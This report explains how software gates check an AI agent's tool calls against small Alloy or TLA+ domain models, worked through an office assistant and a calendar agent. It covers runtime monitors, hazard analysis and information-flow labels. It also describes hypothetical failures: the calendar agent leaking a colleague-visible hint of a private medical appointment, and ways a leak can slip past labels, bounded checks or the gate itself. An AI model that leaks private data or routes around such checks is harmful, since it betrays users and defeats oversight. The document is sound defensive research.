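# Checking AI Agents' Actions Against Lightweight Formal Models

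## What it means for an agent to act under a formal model

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools (such as a file reader, a mail program, or a payment system) and reading what they return. It acts under a formal model when software checks every action it proposes against a domain model before the action takes effect. A domain model describes the situations that can arise in the agent's domain and the actions that lead from one to the next. It is written in a notation with an exact mathematical meaning, so another program, called a model checker, can search it in advance for a sequence of permitted actions that ends badly.

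The idea draws on two traditions. Software engineers have long used small formal models, written in languages such as Alloy and TLA+, to find mistakes in a design before anyone writes the code. Separately, AI safety researchers have argued that powerful systems should come with mathematical guarantees about their effects. Checking an agent's actions against a small model of its domain uses the engineers' tools for a modest version of the safety researchers' aim. The hope is that the agent becomes easier to oversee, because the person or body responsible for noticing and stopping its bad actions (its overseer) has something clearer to examine than a neural network and a long log.

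### The agent's loop

The software developer Simon Willison (2025) heard a short definition of an agent at an Anthropic workshop: "Agents are models using tools in a loop." Anthropic's developer documentation, *How the agent loop works*, describes the steps. The language model receives a request and descriptions of the available tools, then answers with text, tool calls, or both. The surrounding software runs the calls and returns the results to the model, and the cycle repeats until an answer contains no tool call. In the documentation's example, a user asks for a fix to some failing tests. The agent runs the tests and sees three failures, reads two files, edits one of them, runs the tests again and reports that they pass. Harder tasks can take dozens of tool calls.

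The language model acts on files only by emitting a request that ordinary software carries out, so a check can run between the request and the action. A gate is software that runs at this point and can refuse the action. Anthropic's toolkit lets developers add a "hook" here, which is code that can change or block a call before it runs. When a gate refuses a call, the language model receives a rejection message instead of a result, and typically tries something else or reports that it could not proceed.

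A chatbot has a cruder safeguard, the user who reads each answer before acting on it. Agents work for long stretches without that check. "Having AIs that are more autonomous means less oversight," said the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *When Autonomous AI Tests the Limits of Oversight*, adding that agents can work on a problem for hours or days. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), which has more than a hundred contributors, distinguishes agents from earlier generative AI by their ability to act directly on other systems.

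### States, actions and invariants

A domain model defines state variables, which are the facts about the domain that can change, and the values they may have at the start. It also lists the actions, each with a precondition (what must be true for the action to be allowed) and an effect (what is true afterwards). Properties are formal statements of what must hold. The most common kind is an invariant, which must hold in every state the actions can reach. The domain model and its properties together make up a specification.

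Two yes-or-no variables are enough for a first model of an office assistant that can read private files and email people outside the company. The variable *seen* records whether the agent has read private data in this session, and *leaked* records whether private data may have gone to an outsider. A prime marks a variable's value after the action, ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", and ∨ means "or".

| Line | In words | In symbols |
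|---|---|---|
| Start | The agent has seen nothing private and nothing has leaked. | ¬seen ∧ ¬leaked |
| Read a private file | Always allowed. Afterwards the agent has seen private data. | seen′ ∧ (leaked′ = leaked) |
| Email an outsider | Allowed only if the agent has seen nothing private. An email sent after seeing private data would count as a leak. | ¬seen ∧ (seen′ = seen) ∧ (leaked′ = (leaked ∨ seen)) |
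| Invariant | Nothing has leaked. | ¬leaked |

The third line is deliberately crude. The model does not represent what an email contains, so it treats every email sent after a private read as a leak.

This is quick to check by hand. In the initial state, emailing an outsider changes nothing, and reading a private file leads to a state where *seen* is true. In that second state, reading again changes nothing and emailing is forbidden. These are the only two reachable states, and *leaked* is false in both. If we delete the precondition ¬seen from the third line, the agent can read a private file and then email an outsider, which makes *leaked* true. Those two steps form a counterexample, which is a trace (a sequence of states and actions) in which the property fails. Model checkers do the same search over far more states than a person could follow.

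The search tries every possible order of the actions, so it assumes nothing about how the agent chooses and doesn't require anyone to understand the neural network. If a gate enforces the preconditions, the result holds whether the agent is sensible, confused, or following instructions an attacker hid in a web page.

The same scheme works for real tools with little change. *MANTRA* (2026), a system that generates tests of whether tool-using agents follow a procedure, defines its world model as a triple (X, T, δ). X is the set of possible states and T is the set of relevant tools. For each tool t, δ gives a relation δₜ(x, x′, a) between the current state x, the next state x′ and the call's arguments a. In the office example, the email tool's relation never holds when *seen* is true in x.

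### Alloy, TLA+ and the meaning of "lightweight"

The table is already close to TLA+, Leslie Lamport's modelling language. In *A High-Level View of TLA+*, Lamport describes a system by an initial condition and a next-state relation. Together they form a state machine, which allows exactly those sequences of states that begin in a state meeting the initial condition and whose every step the relation allows. TLC, the model checker that engineers most often use with TLA+, generates the reachable states and tests the invariants on them. A model that states only which steps may happen can expose a system that does something wrong, but not one that fails to do what it should. In the office example, an agent that reads one file and then sits idle for ever does not violate such a model. To catch this kind of failure, the modeller must add a fairness condition, which states that certain steps must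 eventually occur.

Alloy, which Daniel Jackson's group developed at MIT, suits domains whose difficulty lies in structure: who belongs to which team, which message carries which file. Everything in it is a set or a relation. An Alloy version of the office rule might read

`no m: Message | some m.to & Outsider and some m.attached & Private`

or, in English, no message both goes to an outsider and carries a private file. The dot follows a relation, so *m.to* is the set of people to whom message *m* goes, and *&* takes what two sets have in common. The user then sets a scope, such as five objects of each type, and the Alloy Analyzer looks for any arrangement within it that breaks the rule. Even that is a vast space. Jackson (2019), in *Alloy*, works out that one relation over five objects has 2²⁵ possible values, and a small design with five such relations about 10³⁷ states. Alloy therefore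 does not go through them one at a time. It translates the question into a single formula over true-or-false variables and hands that to a SAT solver, a program that finds an assignment making such a formula true or shows that none exists, usually after examining a tiny part of the space. Beyond the scope the answer is silent, a limit that needs its own treatment.

Jackson demonstrates the Analyzer on a browser defence against forged requests. The browser labels each request with its origin so that a site can reject requests that another site triggered. The Analyzer found an attack on this design in 30 milliseconds. A page from a good server triggers a request to a bad server, which redirects it back to the good server, and under the modelled rules the browser labels the redirected request as coming from the good server. The study from which Jackson took the example examined five web security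 mechanisms and found three previously unknown vulnerabilities.

Such models are "lightweight" in the sense Jackson and Wing set out in *Lightweight formal methods* (1996). They observed that proving a design correct usually cost about ten times as much as specifying it, and that specification alone often exceeded a project's budget. They proposed methods that are deliberately partial. The language should give up some expressive power so that a machine can analyse it. The model should cover only the details that merit the expense, and nobody should begin one without knowing which risks it addresses and where it will be inadequate. The analysis should aim to find errors reliably, without attempting full proof. They admitted they had no good answer to how several partial models fit together. Jackson's *Micromodels of Software* went further, proposing tiny models of only the tricky parts of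 a design, with the code then checked for conformance to them.

The phrase has since taken on a broader meaning. *Systems Correctness Practices at Amazon Web Services* uses "lightweight formal methods" to include several kinds of automated testing, some of which involve no model checker. This report uses the older meaning. Overseers may find these models hard to read, since, according to the same article, many Amazon engineers struggled to become productive in TLA+, and the company turned to P, a modelling language that looks more like ordinary programming.

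### Explicit models and the ones inside neural networks

AI researchers also use "world model" in a different sense, to mean the internal representation that lets a neural network predict what happens next. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, held that language models have no world model, while allowing that implicit ones might emerge from statistical associations in the training data. This claim is hard to reconcile with agents that now carry a task through dozens of dependent steps. But the case for an explicit model does not depend on that denial, because even if the network's internal model of the office were excellent, an overseer could not read it off the weights, list its assumptions or run TLC on it. Bloomfield and Rushby propose an external guard that simulates each proposed action against a model and checks that the outcome is safe. They are clear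 that the guard can be no better than the model it uses.

An agent that describes its problem in plain language is only partly acting under a formal model. In *Model-First Reasoning LLM Agents*, Kumar and Rana (2025) prompt a language model to list a problem's entities, state variables, constraints, and actions with their preconditions and effects before it plans. They take the scheme from classical AI planning, where the formalisms STRIPS and PDDL require a human designer to supply the same information. They report fewer broken constraints than with prompts that skip this stage, but the evidence is thin because the two researchers rated selected examples themselves, on scales such as low, medium and high. The written model may also be ordinary prose, so no program tests the plan against it, and the method relies on the language model to follow its own description.

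### Guaranteed safe AI, and a smaller promise

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) presents the most ambitious version of the safety idea. Its framework has three components: a world model that describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification that states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that provides a quantitative guarantee, at best a proof, that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. In this framework, the world model should cover all potential future effects relevant to the specification and, where feasible, err on the side of caution.

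The proof holds only relative to the world model, which may be wrong. According to the paper, if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof covering n steps gives a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ that the specification holds in reality. If ε is 0.001, this lower bound is about 61 per cent over 500 steps.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade the specification, world model and verifier on separate scales. The office model's specification belongs at level 3 of 7 because it consists of hand-written rules for limited properties that are easy to formalise. Its world model fits level 3 of 5 because experts could audit it completely. Level 4 requires a verified link to the laws of physics, which no office model has, although the paper does place hand-built models at level 4 or 5, with aircraft controllers among its examples. The verifier is harder to place, because an exhaustive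 search proves properties of the domain model but doesn't show how faithfully the gate and the tools follow it.

The small model therefore gives a much weaker guarantee. If the domain behaves as modelled, no sequence of actions that passes the gate will break the listed properties. The guarantee doesn't cover harm in general, or any route to the outside world that bypasses the gate. But somebody can write the model in an afternoon, and the objection that the world is too complex to model applies only in part to a model of one office's mail.

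### The arrangement, step by step

Put together, the pieces work in this order:

1. People state the domain model and its properties, or review a version that a language model drafted.
2. A model checker searches for a violation, and they repair the specification until it finds none.
3. The agent proposes an action, in the form of a tool call with its arguments.
4. The gate matches the call to an action in the model and tests the precondition in the current state. If the test fails, the gate refuses the call and returns the reason.
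5. If the test succeeds, the tool runs.
6. The gate compares the tool's result with the effect that the model predicted. A mismatch means that the model, or the gate's record of the current state, is wrong.

*Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) combines nearly all of this in one system, using the program verifier Dafny instead of Alloy or TLA+. A language model drafts the rules from policy documents, and people then validate them against the policy clause by clause. Before any tool runs, the agent must also write a plan, which Dafny checks. In one example, Dafny rejects a plan to cancel an airline booking because the plan checks whether the customer booked within the past 24 hours but doesn't check whether any of the flights has already flown. During execution, a monitor checks each tool call. If a tool's result contradicts what the rules guarantee, the system aborts, because checks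 that relied on those rules are no longer reliable.

Across 207 tasks and four language models, every Soteria run conformed to the specifications, compared with at most 93 per cent of runs for the alternatives. The monitor blocks any action that would break the specifications, so full conformance shows that the enforcement works, but not whether the specifications captured what the airline wanted. Task success also rose by between 4.7 and 43.9 percentage points over the best alternative, which is more informative because the design did not guarantee it. He and colleagues attribute this increase to the verified plan, which gives a blocked agent another way forward. *MENTOR* (2026), a gate of similar design, is meant to do the same by returning advice with each refusal, such as a call the agent must make first or corrected arguments.

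### Three claims about oversight

The Singapore document lists runtime assurance, legibility and human oversight as separate principles for managing agents. Describing an arrangement as "easier to oversee" tends to combine the three, but an arrangement could do well on one while doing nothing for the others, so a claim about each needs its own evidence.

*Software refuses bad actions mechanically.* This is the easiest to test, because one can count the violations that get through and the tasks that still reach a correct end. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) combine these counts in a "safe success rate", the share of tasks that an agent completes correctly without breaking the safety property. Their review of 38 studies found that runtime monitoring is the most mature way of enforcing rules on agents, but that its guarantees cover only single steps or short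 sequences of steps. They also gave seven of the field's nine principal findings the lowest grade of certainty.

An agent's wrong beliefs may show earlier if it must commit to a model and to predicted effects. Suppose it believes that a booking is still open when it has closed. The error could show up in the plan, or at the first result that contradicts a prediction, instead of in a customer's complaint a week later. Kumar and Rana make a similar claim when they write that an externalised model makes violations "visible and diagnosable". A proper test would give agents false beliefs and record whether, and when, anything in the setup exposes them.

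Testing whether a formal model helps people judge an agent more accurately or faster requires an experiment, not just agent benchmarks. Reviewers, some with the domain model and some without, would try to spot bad behaviour within a time limit. In Jackson's experience, the examples Alloy generates expose basic misunderstandings, including about which properties matter, which gives some reason for optimism. But those were designers looking at their own designs. An overseer who finds the notation as hard as Amazon's engineers found TLA+ may understand only that the check passed, and approve the action on that basis.

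## Writing the domain model and its properties

The office assistant's model fitted into a short table because somebody had already decided what could go wrong. For a real agent, making that decision is the first step. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) starts with a vague worry about one small agent and develops it into an Alloy model.

Their agent resolves clashes in a user's calendar. It has three tools: `list_events` returns every event with its details, `update_event` changes one event, and `send_email` sends a message to an address. In the example, the user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at noon tomorrow, when they already have a work meeting with Bob. The agent offers to move the meeting to 3 p.m., and the user agrees. The agent then sends Bob an email whose title gives the treatment as the reason for the change.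 No attacker is involved, and every tool works correctly. The harm comes from reading the calendar and then writing to a colleague, both of which the agent's job requires.

### From losses to requirements

Doshi and colleagues look for such combinations with System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method engineers use for aircraft and autonomous vehicles. In Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018), analysts start from what each stakeholder values and turn each value into a loss, an outcome the stakeholder finds unacceptable. They then look for hazards, which are system states that would lead to a loss under worst-case conditions outside the system. The calendar's user values privacy, so a colleague learning of the treatment is a loss. The hazard is an email to Bob that contains details of the appointment. The designers can't control whether Bob opens it, which is why the method distinguishes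 hazards from losses. Inverting the hazard gives the constraint that emails must not contain such details.

The analysts next draw the system as a set of controllers that issue commands and receive feedback, and ask how each command could be unsafe. A controller may fail to issue a needed command, issue a harmful one, issue a command at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stop a continuous command, such as braking, too soon or too late. If the calendar agent fails to send its email, Bob waits in an empty room at noon. If it sends the email before the update has succeeded, he may turn up at three for a meeting that is still at noon. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) gives each case fixed wording, such as "shall provide" the command under one condition and "shall not provide" it under another.

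In STPA, every controller has a "process model", a representation of what it controls. For a gate, this is the domain model. The *STPA Handbook* treats errors in the process model as a cause of unsafe commands, such as when the model represents a climbing aircraft as descending.

It is hard to know when such an analysis is finished. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, used a language model to help apply a modified STPA to a small app that recommends walking trails. Starting from 20 stakeholders, they identified 145 losses and 1,159 hazards in a few minutes, for less than two dollars. Some were far from obvious, such as sending walkers into ecologically sensitive areas. They merged the hazards into 50, though the handbook's rule of thumb is at most seven to ten, and then designed controls for only three. Listing hazards is now cheap, but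 someone still has to choose which ones to ignore, and the model checker will not flag the hazards left out.

Doshi and colleagues end up with two requirements for the calendar agent. The privacy requirement limits notification emails to the event's essential details (time, location, title and description) and excludes private information, such as personal reasons for a change, unless the user authorises it. Under the notification requirement, the agent must promptly tell all other attendees whenever it updates an event.

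### Two rules that a program can test

No program can test these requirements as written, because nothing in the calendar defines "private" or "promptly". In *What TLA+ can and can't check*, the TLA+ consultant Hillel Wayne (2026) regards this as the most obvious limit of formal methods: someone who cannot formalise what a bird is cannot prove that an app recognises birds.

Doshi and colleagues therefore replace each requirement with a more precise rule, which they call a specification and the office example called a property. Under the privacy rule, an event's details are private from anyone who does not attend it, and information derived from other information is at least as private as its source. No email may contain data that is private from its recipient. Users can explicitly confirm privacy labels. Under the notification rule, every update must be "directly followed by one send_email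 to every event attendee".

The rules are testable, but they don't mean quite the same thing as the requirements. The privacy rule lets all forty attendees of a staff meeting read a confidential note in the meeting's description. The notification rule replaces "promptly" with an order of steps, so an email sent three hours later satisfies it if the agent did nothing in between. It also changes "other" attendees to "every" attendee, so the user gets an email about a change they have just approved.

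### The model in Alloy

Doshi and colleagues built an Alloy model containing the steps of a run, the tools and the messages, with labels for confidentiality and integrity. The much smaller version below models the same agent but keeps only the parts needed for the privacy rule.

```
open util/ordering[Step]

sig Person {}
sig Event { attendees: set Person }

abstract sig Step {}
sig ListEvents  extends Step { shown: set Event }
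sig UpdateEvent extends Step { changed: one Event }
sig SendEmail   extends Step { to: one Person, uses: set Event }

fact { all s: SendEmail | s.uses in (prevs[s] & ListEvents).shown }

pred private_leak { some s: SendEmail, e: s.uses | s.to not in e.attendees }
pred cautious { all s: SendEmail, e: (prevs[s] & ListEvents).shown | s.to in e.attendees }

check { not private_leak } for 5
check { cautious implies not private_leak } for 5
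```

The `open` line loads a library that puts the steps of a run in order. The next two lines declare people and events. Each event has a set of attendees, which also serves as its confidentiality label because the privacy rule lets exactly these people read the event. The `abstract` line requires every step to be one of the three tool calls declared below it. `ListEvents` records which events the agent saw, `UpdateEvent` records which event it changed, and `SendEmail` records the recipient and the events whose details went into the text.

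The `fact` is an assumption, so the Analyzer considers only runs that obey it. It restricts each email to drawing on events that an earlier step showed to the agent (`prevs[s]` is the set of steps before *s*). The predicate `private_leak` is true of a run if some email draws on an event that its recipient does not attend. The predicate `cautious` is a candidate policy for the gate that allows an email only if its recipient attends every event the agent has seen so far. It doesn't refer to `uses`, because a gate can record what the agent has read but cannot detect which parts of it shaped the email.

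The first `check` tests the agent without a policy. It fails because the agent can list the events, including the appointment, and send Bob a text that draws on it. The second `check` passes under the `cautious` policy. We can see why without the Analyzer, because an email can use only what the agent has seen, and the policy lets the recipient read all of that.

Doshi and colleagues report the same pair of results for their fuller model. Without policies, the Analyzer quickly finds private data leaking into an external email. Once the model requires steps such as user confirmation, the Analyzer finds no leak within its bound. These results show that one can write down and analyse the rules, but they aren't evidence about a running agent, because the researchers had not yet built the gate.

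### Asking for something the agent should be able to do

The `cautious` policy has a serious fault that neither check can find. To expose it, one has to ask for a run that ought to be possible:

```
pred useful {
  cautious
  some l: ListEvents, u: UpdateEvent, s: SendEmail, appt: l.shown {
    lt[l, u] and lt[u, s]
    s.to in u.changed.attendees - appt.attendees
  }
}
run useful for 5
```

The `run` command searches for an example instead of a counterexample. The conditions describe a run in which the agent sees an appointment, then changes a meeting, then emails somebody who attends the meeting but not the appointment (`lt` means "comes before"). This is the agent's job, but no such run exists. The policy prevents leaks by forbidding the agent to tell Bob anything once it has seen the appointment. The office assistant's rule worked in much the same way and would have made this agent useless.

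A check can also pass because the model never reaches the situation the check covers. In *Proving What's Possible*, Wayne (2026) gives the example of a worker that must always eventually leave its "Retry" state. The model checker confirms this property even if the worker can never enter that state, because the property is then trivially true. Wayne therefore checks what is possible mainly to test whether he has written the specification properly. Doshi and colleagues did this for the calendar and confirmed that their policies still let the agent create an event, reschedule it and email the participants without a leak.

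A better policy limits what goes into the email. Suppose `SendEmail` has another field, `given`, for the events that ordinary software passes to a separate language model call. That call only writes the email's text. The `fact` then becomes `s.uses in s.given`, and the policy requires the recipient to attend every event in `given`. Now `useful` has an example in which the agent sees both events and moves the meeting, but the writing call receives only the meeting's record. Doshi and colleagues mention this kind of masking as a more flexible alternative to banning email after the calendar has been read.

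### What the wording had hidden

The notification rule is clear when Bob is the only person to notify, but it has no obvious meaning once Carol also attends the meeting. Only one step can directly follow the update, and the email tool takes one address, so no run can satisfy a literal translation of the rule for both attendees. If the modeller writes that translation as a `fact`, the search excludes every run that updates a meeting with two attendees and misses any leak in those runs.

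One way to repair the rule is to add a variable, *owed*, for the people who have yet to hear about a change:

- The agent may update event *e* only if *owed* is empty. Afterwards, owed′ = attendees(e) \ {user}.
- It may send a notification to person *p* only if *p* is in *owed*. Afterwards, owed′ = owed \ {p}.
- It may do anything else only if *owed* is empty.

This specifies that the emails go out in any order, one to each person, with nothing in between. A different modeller might let the agent consult the calendar between two emails, and the original sentence allows either choice. It also leaves open whether "attendee" means an attendee before or after the update. If the update removes Carol from the meeting and "attendee" refers to the later list, the agent doesn't have to email her, and the privacy rule would now forbid telling her why.

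The two rules can also contradict each other. The agent chose 3 p.m. because of the appointment, so the new time is derived from the appointment and, by the privacy rule, is at least as private. Bob does not attend the appointment, so the privacy rule forbids emailing him the new time, while the other rule requires it. The Alloy fragment misses this contradiction because its updates don't change the labels. In a model that contains *owed* and also tracks derived information, the agent gets stuck, because it may not email Bob and may not do anything else until it has. TLC would find this because it checks by default that some further step is always possible, as *Can we have reachability properties in TLA⁺?* (Helwer, 2026) explains. Doshi and colleagues allow disclosures that the user confirms, as one of four responses to a flagged action, but here that would require a confirmation for nearly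 every rescheduled meeting.

Careful readers can miss such gaps in prose. *Alloy caught what we missed!* describes a case from Grace Commons, a library of software patterns, whose design required a signed attestation behind every grant or withdrawal of a permission. The developers refined the text for several days before modelling it in Alloy, which produced an example where a single attestation served for both a grant and a withdrawal. They had dismissed this possibility in review because their own message format prevented it, but the specification did not require that format. The discussion under the post also cautions against using a `fact` that merely repeats what the declarations guarantee. If someone later weakens the declarations, the `fact` restores the guarantee and hides the mistake, whereas a `check` would fail and reveal it.

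### How much to put in

According to *A primer on formal verification and TLA+* (Vanlightly, 2023), a TLA+ model describes a system's design and leaves out the implementation. The modeller must still choose which parts of the design to include. The Alloy fragment does not represent time, so it cannot express the rule that the agent must not double-book the user, even though the agent's whole purpose is to resolve clashes. It also does not divide events into fields, so each event is either wholly readable or wholly private. The model therefore cannot express that colleagues may know the user is busy at noon but not why.

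One sensible test for including a detail in the model is whether any property depends on it. Preventing double-booking requires times, but neither rule requires the text of the email. Another test is whether the gate could observe the detail at run time. Separate labels for titles and times are of little use if the calendar software doesn't supply them, because the gate would have to guess. Doshi and colleagues therefore propose extending the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools, so that tools must declare what they can do, how confidential their data is and how far to trust their output. For tools from an open market, someone would also have to verify the declarations.

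The modeller also chooses the model's boundary. The *STPA Handbook* calls a system "an abstraction conceived by the analyst" and advises including the parts over which the designers have some control, so Bob's decision to forward an email falls outside. Doshi and colleagues argue for restricting the agent as well, to a narrow purpose, because it is difficult to state precise safety requirements for a general-purpose agent. This restriction makes the modelling feasible but excludes the general assistants and coding agents that many people use.

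*Specification Engineering* (Chechik, Kang and colleagues, 2025) describes a seminar at which Federico Mora pointed out that a specification that is too restrictive blocks valid programs, while one that is too forgiving lets incorrect ones through. The only remedy is validation, which means comparing the model with the world and with what people intended. The `useful` predicate is a small part of that validation. At the same seminar, Pamela Zave said that 62 per cent of the code in her Alloy model of network architecture exists purely for validation. Her figure suggests that modellers should expect to spend longer finding out whether a model is the right one than writing it.

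### What kinds of property the tools can check

TLA+ can directly handle some of the properties an overseer wants to check but cannot handle others at all, depending on what it would take to prove each one false. The table gives an example of each kind of property for the calendar agent.

| Kind of property | Calendar example | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant | No email contains details that its recipient may not read. | One run that reaches a bad state |
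| Step property | The agent never updates an event while somebody is still owed an email. | One run that contains a bad step |
| Liveness | Everyone who is owed an email eventually gets it. | One complete run in which somebody never does |
| Reachability | The agent can move a meeting and tell Bob. | A search of all runs that finds none |
| Reachability from every state | The user can always stop the agent. | One state from which no run leads to a stop |
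| Statistical | At most one email in a thousand goes to the wrong person. | Frequencies across many runs |
| Comparison of runs | The appointment's title makes no difference to what Bob receives. | Two runs that differ only in the title and in what Bob receives |

A TLA+ property must hold for each run considered on its own, which covers the first three rows. Wayne explains why the others don't qualify. Invariants and step properties are both safety properties, meaning roughly that something bad never happens. An agent violates a safety property at a specific step, and a gate can refuse that step. Liveness means that something good eventually happens. A log of an unfinished run can't show that a liveness property has been violated, because the email might still be sent, and a gate that can only refuse actions can't make the agent send it. Using the variable *owed* to block all other work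 until the emails have been sent gets around part of the problem, but it doesn't help if the agent simply stops.

Even safety properties in TLA+ can describe only single states and single steps. A property that spans several steps, such as "delete" followed by "undo" restoring the original, needs an extra variable that records what happened, and *owed* is one such variable. TLA+ also describes the order of events, not real time, so no wording could have captured "promptly".

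A well-known workaround for checking reachability is to claim that the desired state never occurs, run the checker, and hope for a counterexample (Wayne, 2023, *What TLA+ Can't Check*). Each state needs a separate run. According to Helwer, TLC now has a trial feature that checks directly whether any run reaches a given state, but it still cannot check that the state remains reachable from everywhere. He sketches a method in which the checker would explore all the states, then start from those where the property holds and work backwards through every step that leads to them. Any state it does not reach this way would be a counterexample.

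An overseer might want that last kind of check for the claim that the user can always stop the agent, but it is more useful to know that the stop action is available in every state and that the agent does nothing more once the user has taken it. In *Proving Possibility Properties* (1998), Lamport questions the use of knowing that a letter *might* appear on the screen after somebody presses its key, and the same doubt applies to a stop button. TLC can already check both stop properties, because availability concerns a single step and the other is an ordinary safety property, so rephrasing a requirement like this is better than waiting for a new feature.

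Statistical properties need a different tool, such as the probabilistic model checker PRISM. It can express that a system reaches agreement at least 20 per cent of the time, but it cannot handle tuples or strings, as Wayne notes in *Hypermodeling Hyperproperties*. It would also need a probability for each of the agent's choices, which the calendar model deliberately omits.

### Whether a secret influenced the email

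Suppose the agent never mentions an appointment's title, but writes "for personal reasons" when the appointment is medical and "because of a clash" when it is not. After a few such emails, Bob can tell which appointments are medical. Nobody could find this leak by examining one email or one run, because it consists of the difference between what Bob receives when the appointment is medical and what he would have received otherwise.

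Lamport and Schneider (2021), in *Verifying Hyperproperties with TLA*, define a property as something true or false of one execution, and a hyperproperty as something true or false of a set of executions. The demand that private data should not influence what an outsider sees is a hyperproperty called noninterference. If Bob(r) stands for everything Bob receives in run r, its simplest form is

∀ r₁, r₂: (r₁ and r₂ differ only in private data) ⇒ Bob(r₁) = Bob(r₂)

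Model checkers can test this through self-composition, which combines two copies of the original model into a larger one and runs them side by side. "Both copies have sent Bob the same emails" is then an ordinary property of the larger model.

The trick doesn't work for an agent because the domain model assumes nothing about how the agent chooses, which is also what made the model attractive. Two copies may send different emails for no reason, so the formula fails immediately. A weaker version requires only that every email possible with one title is also possible with the other. This holds trivially, because the model allows the same emails whatever the title is. But Lamport and Schneider warn that a hyperproperty can hold of a high-level design and fail in an implementation that follows it. A real agent may follow the model and still write "for personal reasons" only when the appointment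 is medical.

Labels replace the comparison between runs with bookkeeping inside one run. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), which presents a system called FIDES, a label can be the set of users who may read a piece of data. Anything made from several inputs is then readable only by people who may read all of them:

readers(output) = readers(input₁) ∩ … ∩ readers(inputₙ)

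*Flowsh* (2026) states the rule that data may leave the system only if every recipient is allowed to read it. The `cautious` policy applies this rule to everything the agent has seen.

Labels can be too strict a substitute for noninterference because they count every input as an influence, even one that made no difference to the output. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls propagating labels through language models an open problem, because for now one can only assume that the output depends on every input. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) adds that an agent's accumulated label can quickly become too restrictive. *GIF* (2026) instead tries to measure how strongly each input affected the output, so that only strong influences trigger enforcement.

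Labels can also be too lax, because information travels through decisions as well as through text. The masked email writer never sees the appointment, but the agent's planner does, and it decides whether Bob gets an email and which new time the email contains. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) points out that FIDES ignores this route, so its guarantee is weaker than noninterference. *SPA* (2026) covers the route by giving every step the labels of the decisions that caused it. For the calendar agent, this brings back the earlier contradiction, because the private appointment is the reason for sending the email.

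Full noninterference is therefore impossible for an agent with this job. Bob gets an email only if there is an appointment, so somebody has to decide that he may learn that much. Security researchers call such an exception declassification. According to *Agent libOS* (2026), a declassification policy may specify what may be released, by whom, where and when. For the calendar, the agent may release a meeting's new start time, through the email tool, to the meeting's attendees, straight after an update. With this exception the two rules no longer conflict, and a checker can confirm that nothing else is released. But if the agent tends to choose 3 p.m. after medical appointments and the next morning after all others, the permitted start time reveals the private fact even though every label is correct.

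## Checking the model within bounds: what is caught and what is missed

Both checks in the calendar fragment end with `for 5`, which limits the Alloy Analyzer to five people, five events and runs of five steps. A real user has more colleagues than that, and a real agent may make dozens of tool calls for one request. When the Analyzer reports no leak, it has searched every case within these limits but nothing larger. The result is useful only if real faults also show up in cases this small. Experience suggests that they usually do when we reduce the number of objects, but often don't when we shorten the runs.

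### From a scope to a formula

The Analyzer gives every possible fact its own true-or-false variable. At scope 5, the relation `attendees` could link any of five events to any of five people, so it becomes 25 variables. Write a(e, p) for "person p attends event e", t(s, p) for "step s sends an email to p", and u(s, e) for "that email draws on event e". The predicate `private_leak` is then true if, for at least one choice of s, e and p,

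u(s, e) ∧ t(s, p) ∧ ¬a(e, p)

There are 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 such choices, and the Analyzer writes them all out, joined by "or". It translates the declarations and each `fact` in the same way, joins everything with "and", and hands the formula to a SAT solver. The Analyzer turns any solution back into people, events and steps and displays it as a counterexample. If there is no solution, the check passes. If a counterexample exists within the scope, this search will find one. *CDDiff* (2014), which uses Alloy to compare versions of a software design, states that if a difference of size k or less exists, the analysis at scope k finds it.

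The number of cases grows very fast. A binary relation over n objects can include or omit each of n² pairs, so it has 2^(n²) possible values.

| Objects | Pairs | Possible relations | Different after renaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 512 | 104 |
| 4 | 16 | 65,536 | 3,044 |
| 5 | 25 | 33,554,432 | 291,968 |
| 6 | 36 | 68,719,476,736 | 96,928,992 |

The last column accounts for symmetry. The calendar fragment never names Bob or Carol, so swapping two people throughout a run produces an equivalent run. Alloy adds constraints that exclude many of these duplicates before the solver starts. With five objects, symmetry can reduce the work by a factor of about 115, but adding a sixth object multiplies the remaining work by more than 300.

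The calendar fragment has five binary relations (`attendees`, `shown`, `changed`, `to` and `uses`) and therefore 125 variables at scope 5, as many as the small design in Jackson's example. A SAT solver can handle the resulting combinations because one deduction can save it from checking an enormous number of them. For instance, once it deduces that an email uses no events, it doesn't need to check who attends which event.

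### How TLC enumerates states

TLC, the usual model checker for TLA+, starts by putting the initial states in a queue. It then repeatedly takes the first state from the queue and computes every state that a single action can produce from it. It tests the invariants on each state it has not already checked and adds that state to the queue. The search ends when TLC finds a violation or the queue is empty. TLC normally visits states in order of the number of actions needed to reach them, so the first violation it reports has the shortest possible trace.

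This procedure needs no limit on the number of steps. A run that returns to a state already seen adds nothing to the queue, so a finite set of states can cover runs of any length. The user must still fix the number of people and events, and TLC has to keep a record of every state it has found. Suppose the calendar model records whether the user has agreed to let each of five people see each of five events. Those 25 records alone can have 33,554,432 combinations of values, and ten more yes-or-no variables can multiply that by 1,024, a growth that engineers call state explosion.

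A model that is too complex to verify can be split into partial models. In *Comparisons of Alloy and Spin*, Zave presents four successive models of a single network channel, written for Spin, another checker that enumerates states. Each model adds some behaviour and drops some that she already understands. She writes that one model containing everything would be impossible to verify. Splitting the model raises the problem of how the partial models fit together, which Jackson and Wing left open.

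### The small scope hypothesis

Alloy's approach depends on what Jackson calls the small scope hypothesis, which holds that most faults have a small counterexample. This is an observation about the mistakes people make, not a theorem, and exceptions are easy to write. For example, the claim that no event has six attendees passes at scope 5 and fails at scope 6. In the notation of *Modal Object Diagrams* (2014), a model M may satisfy a property P at bound k, written M ⊨ₖ P, without satisfying P in general.

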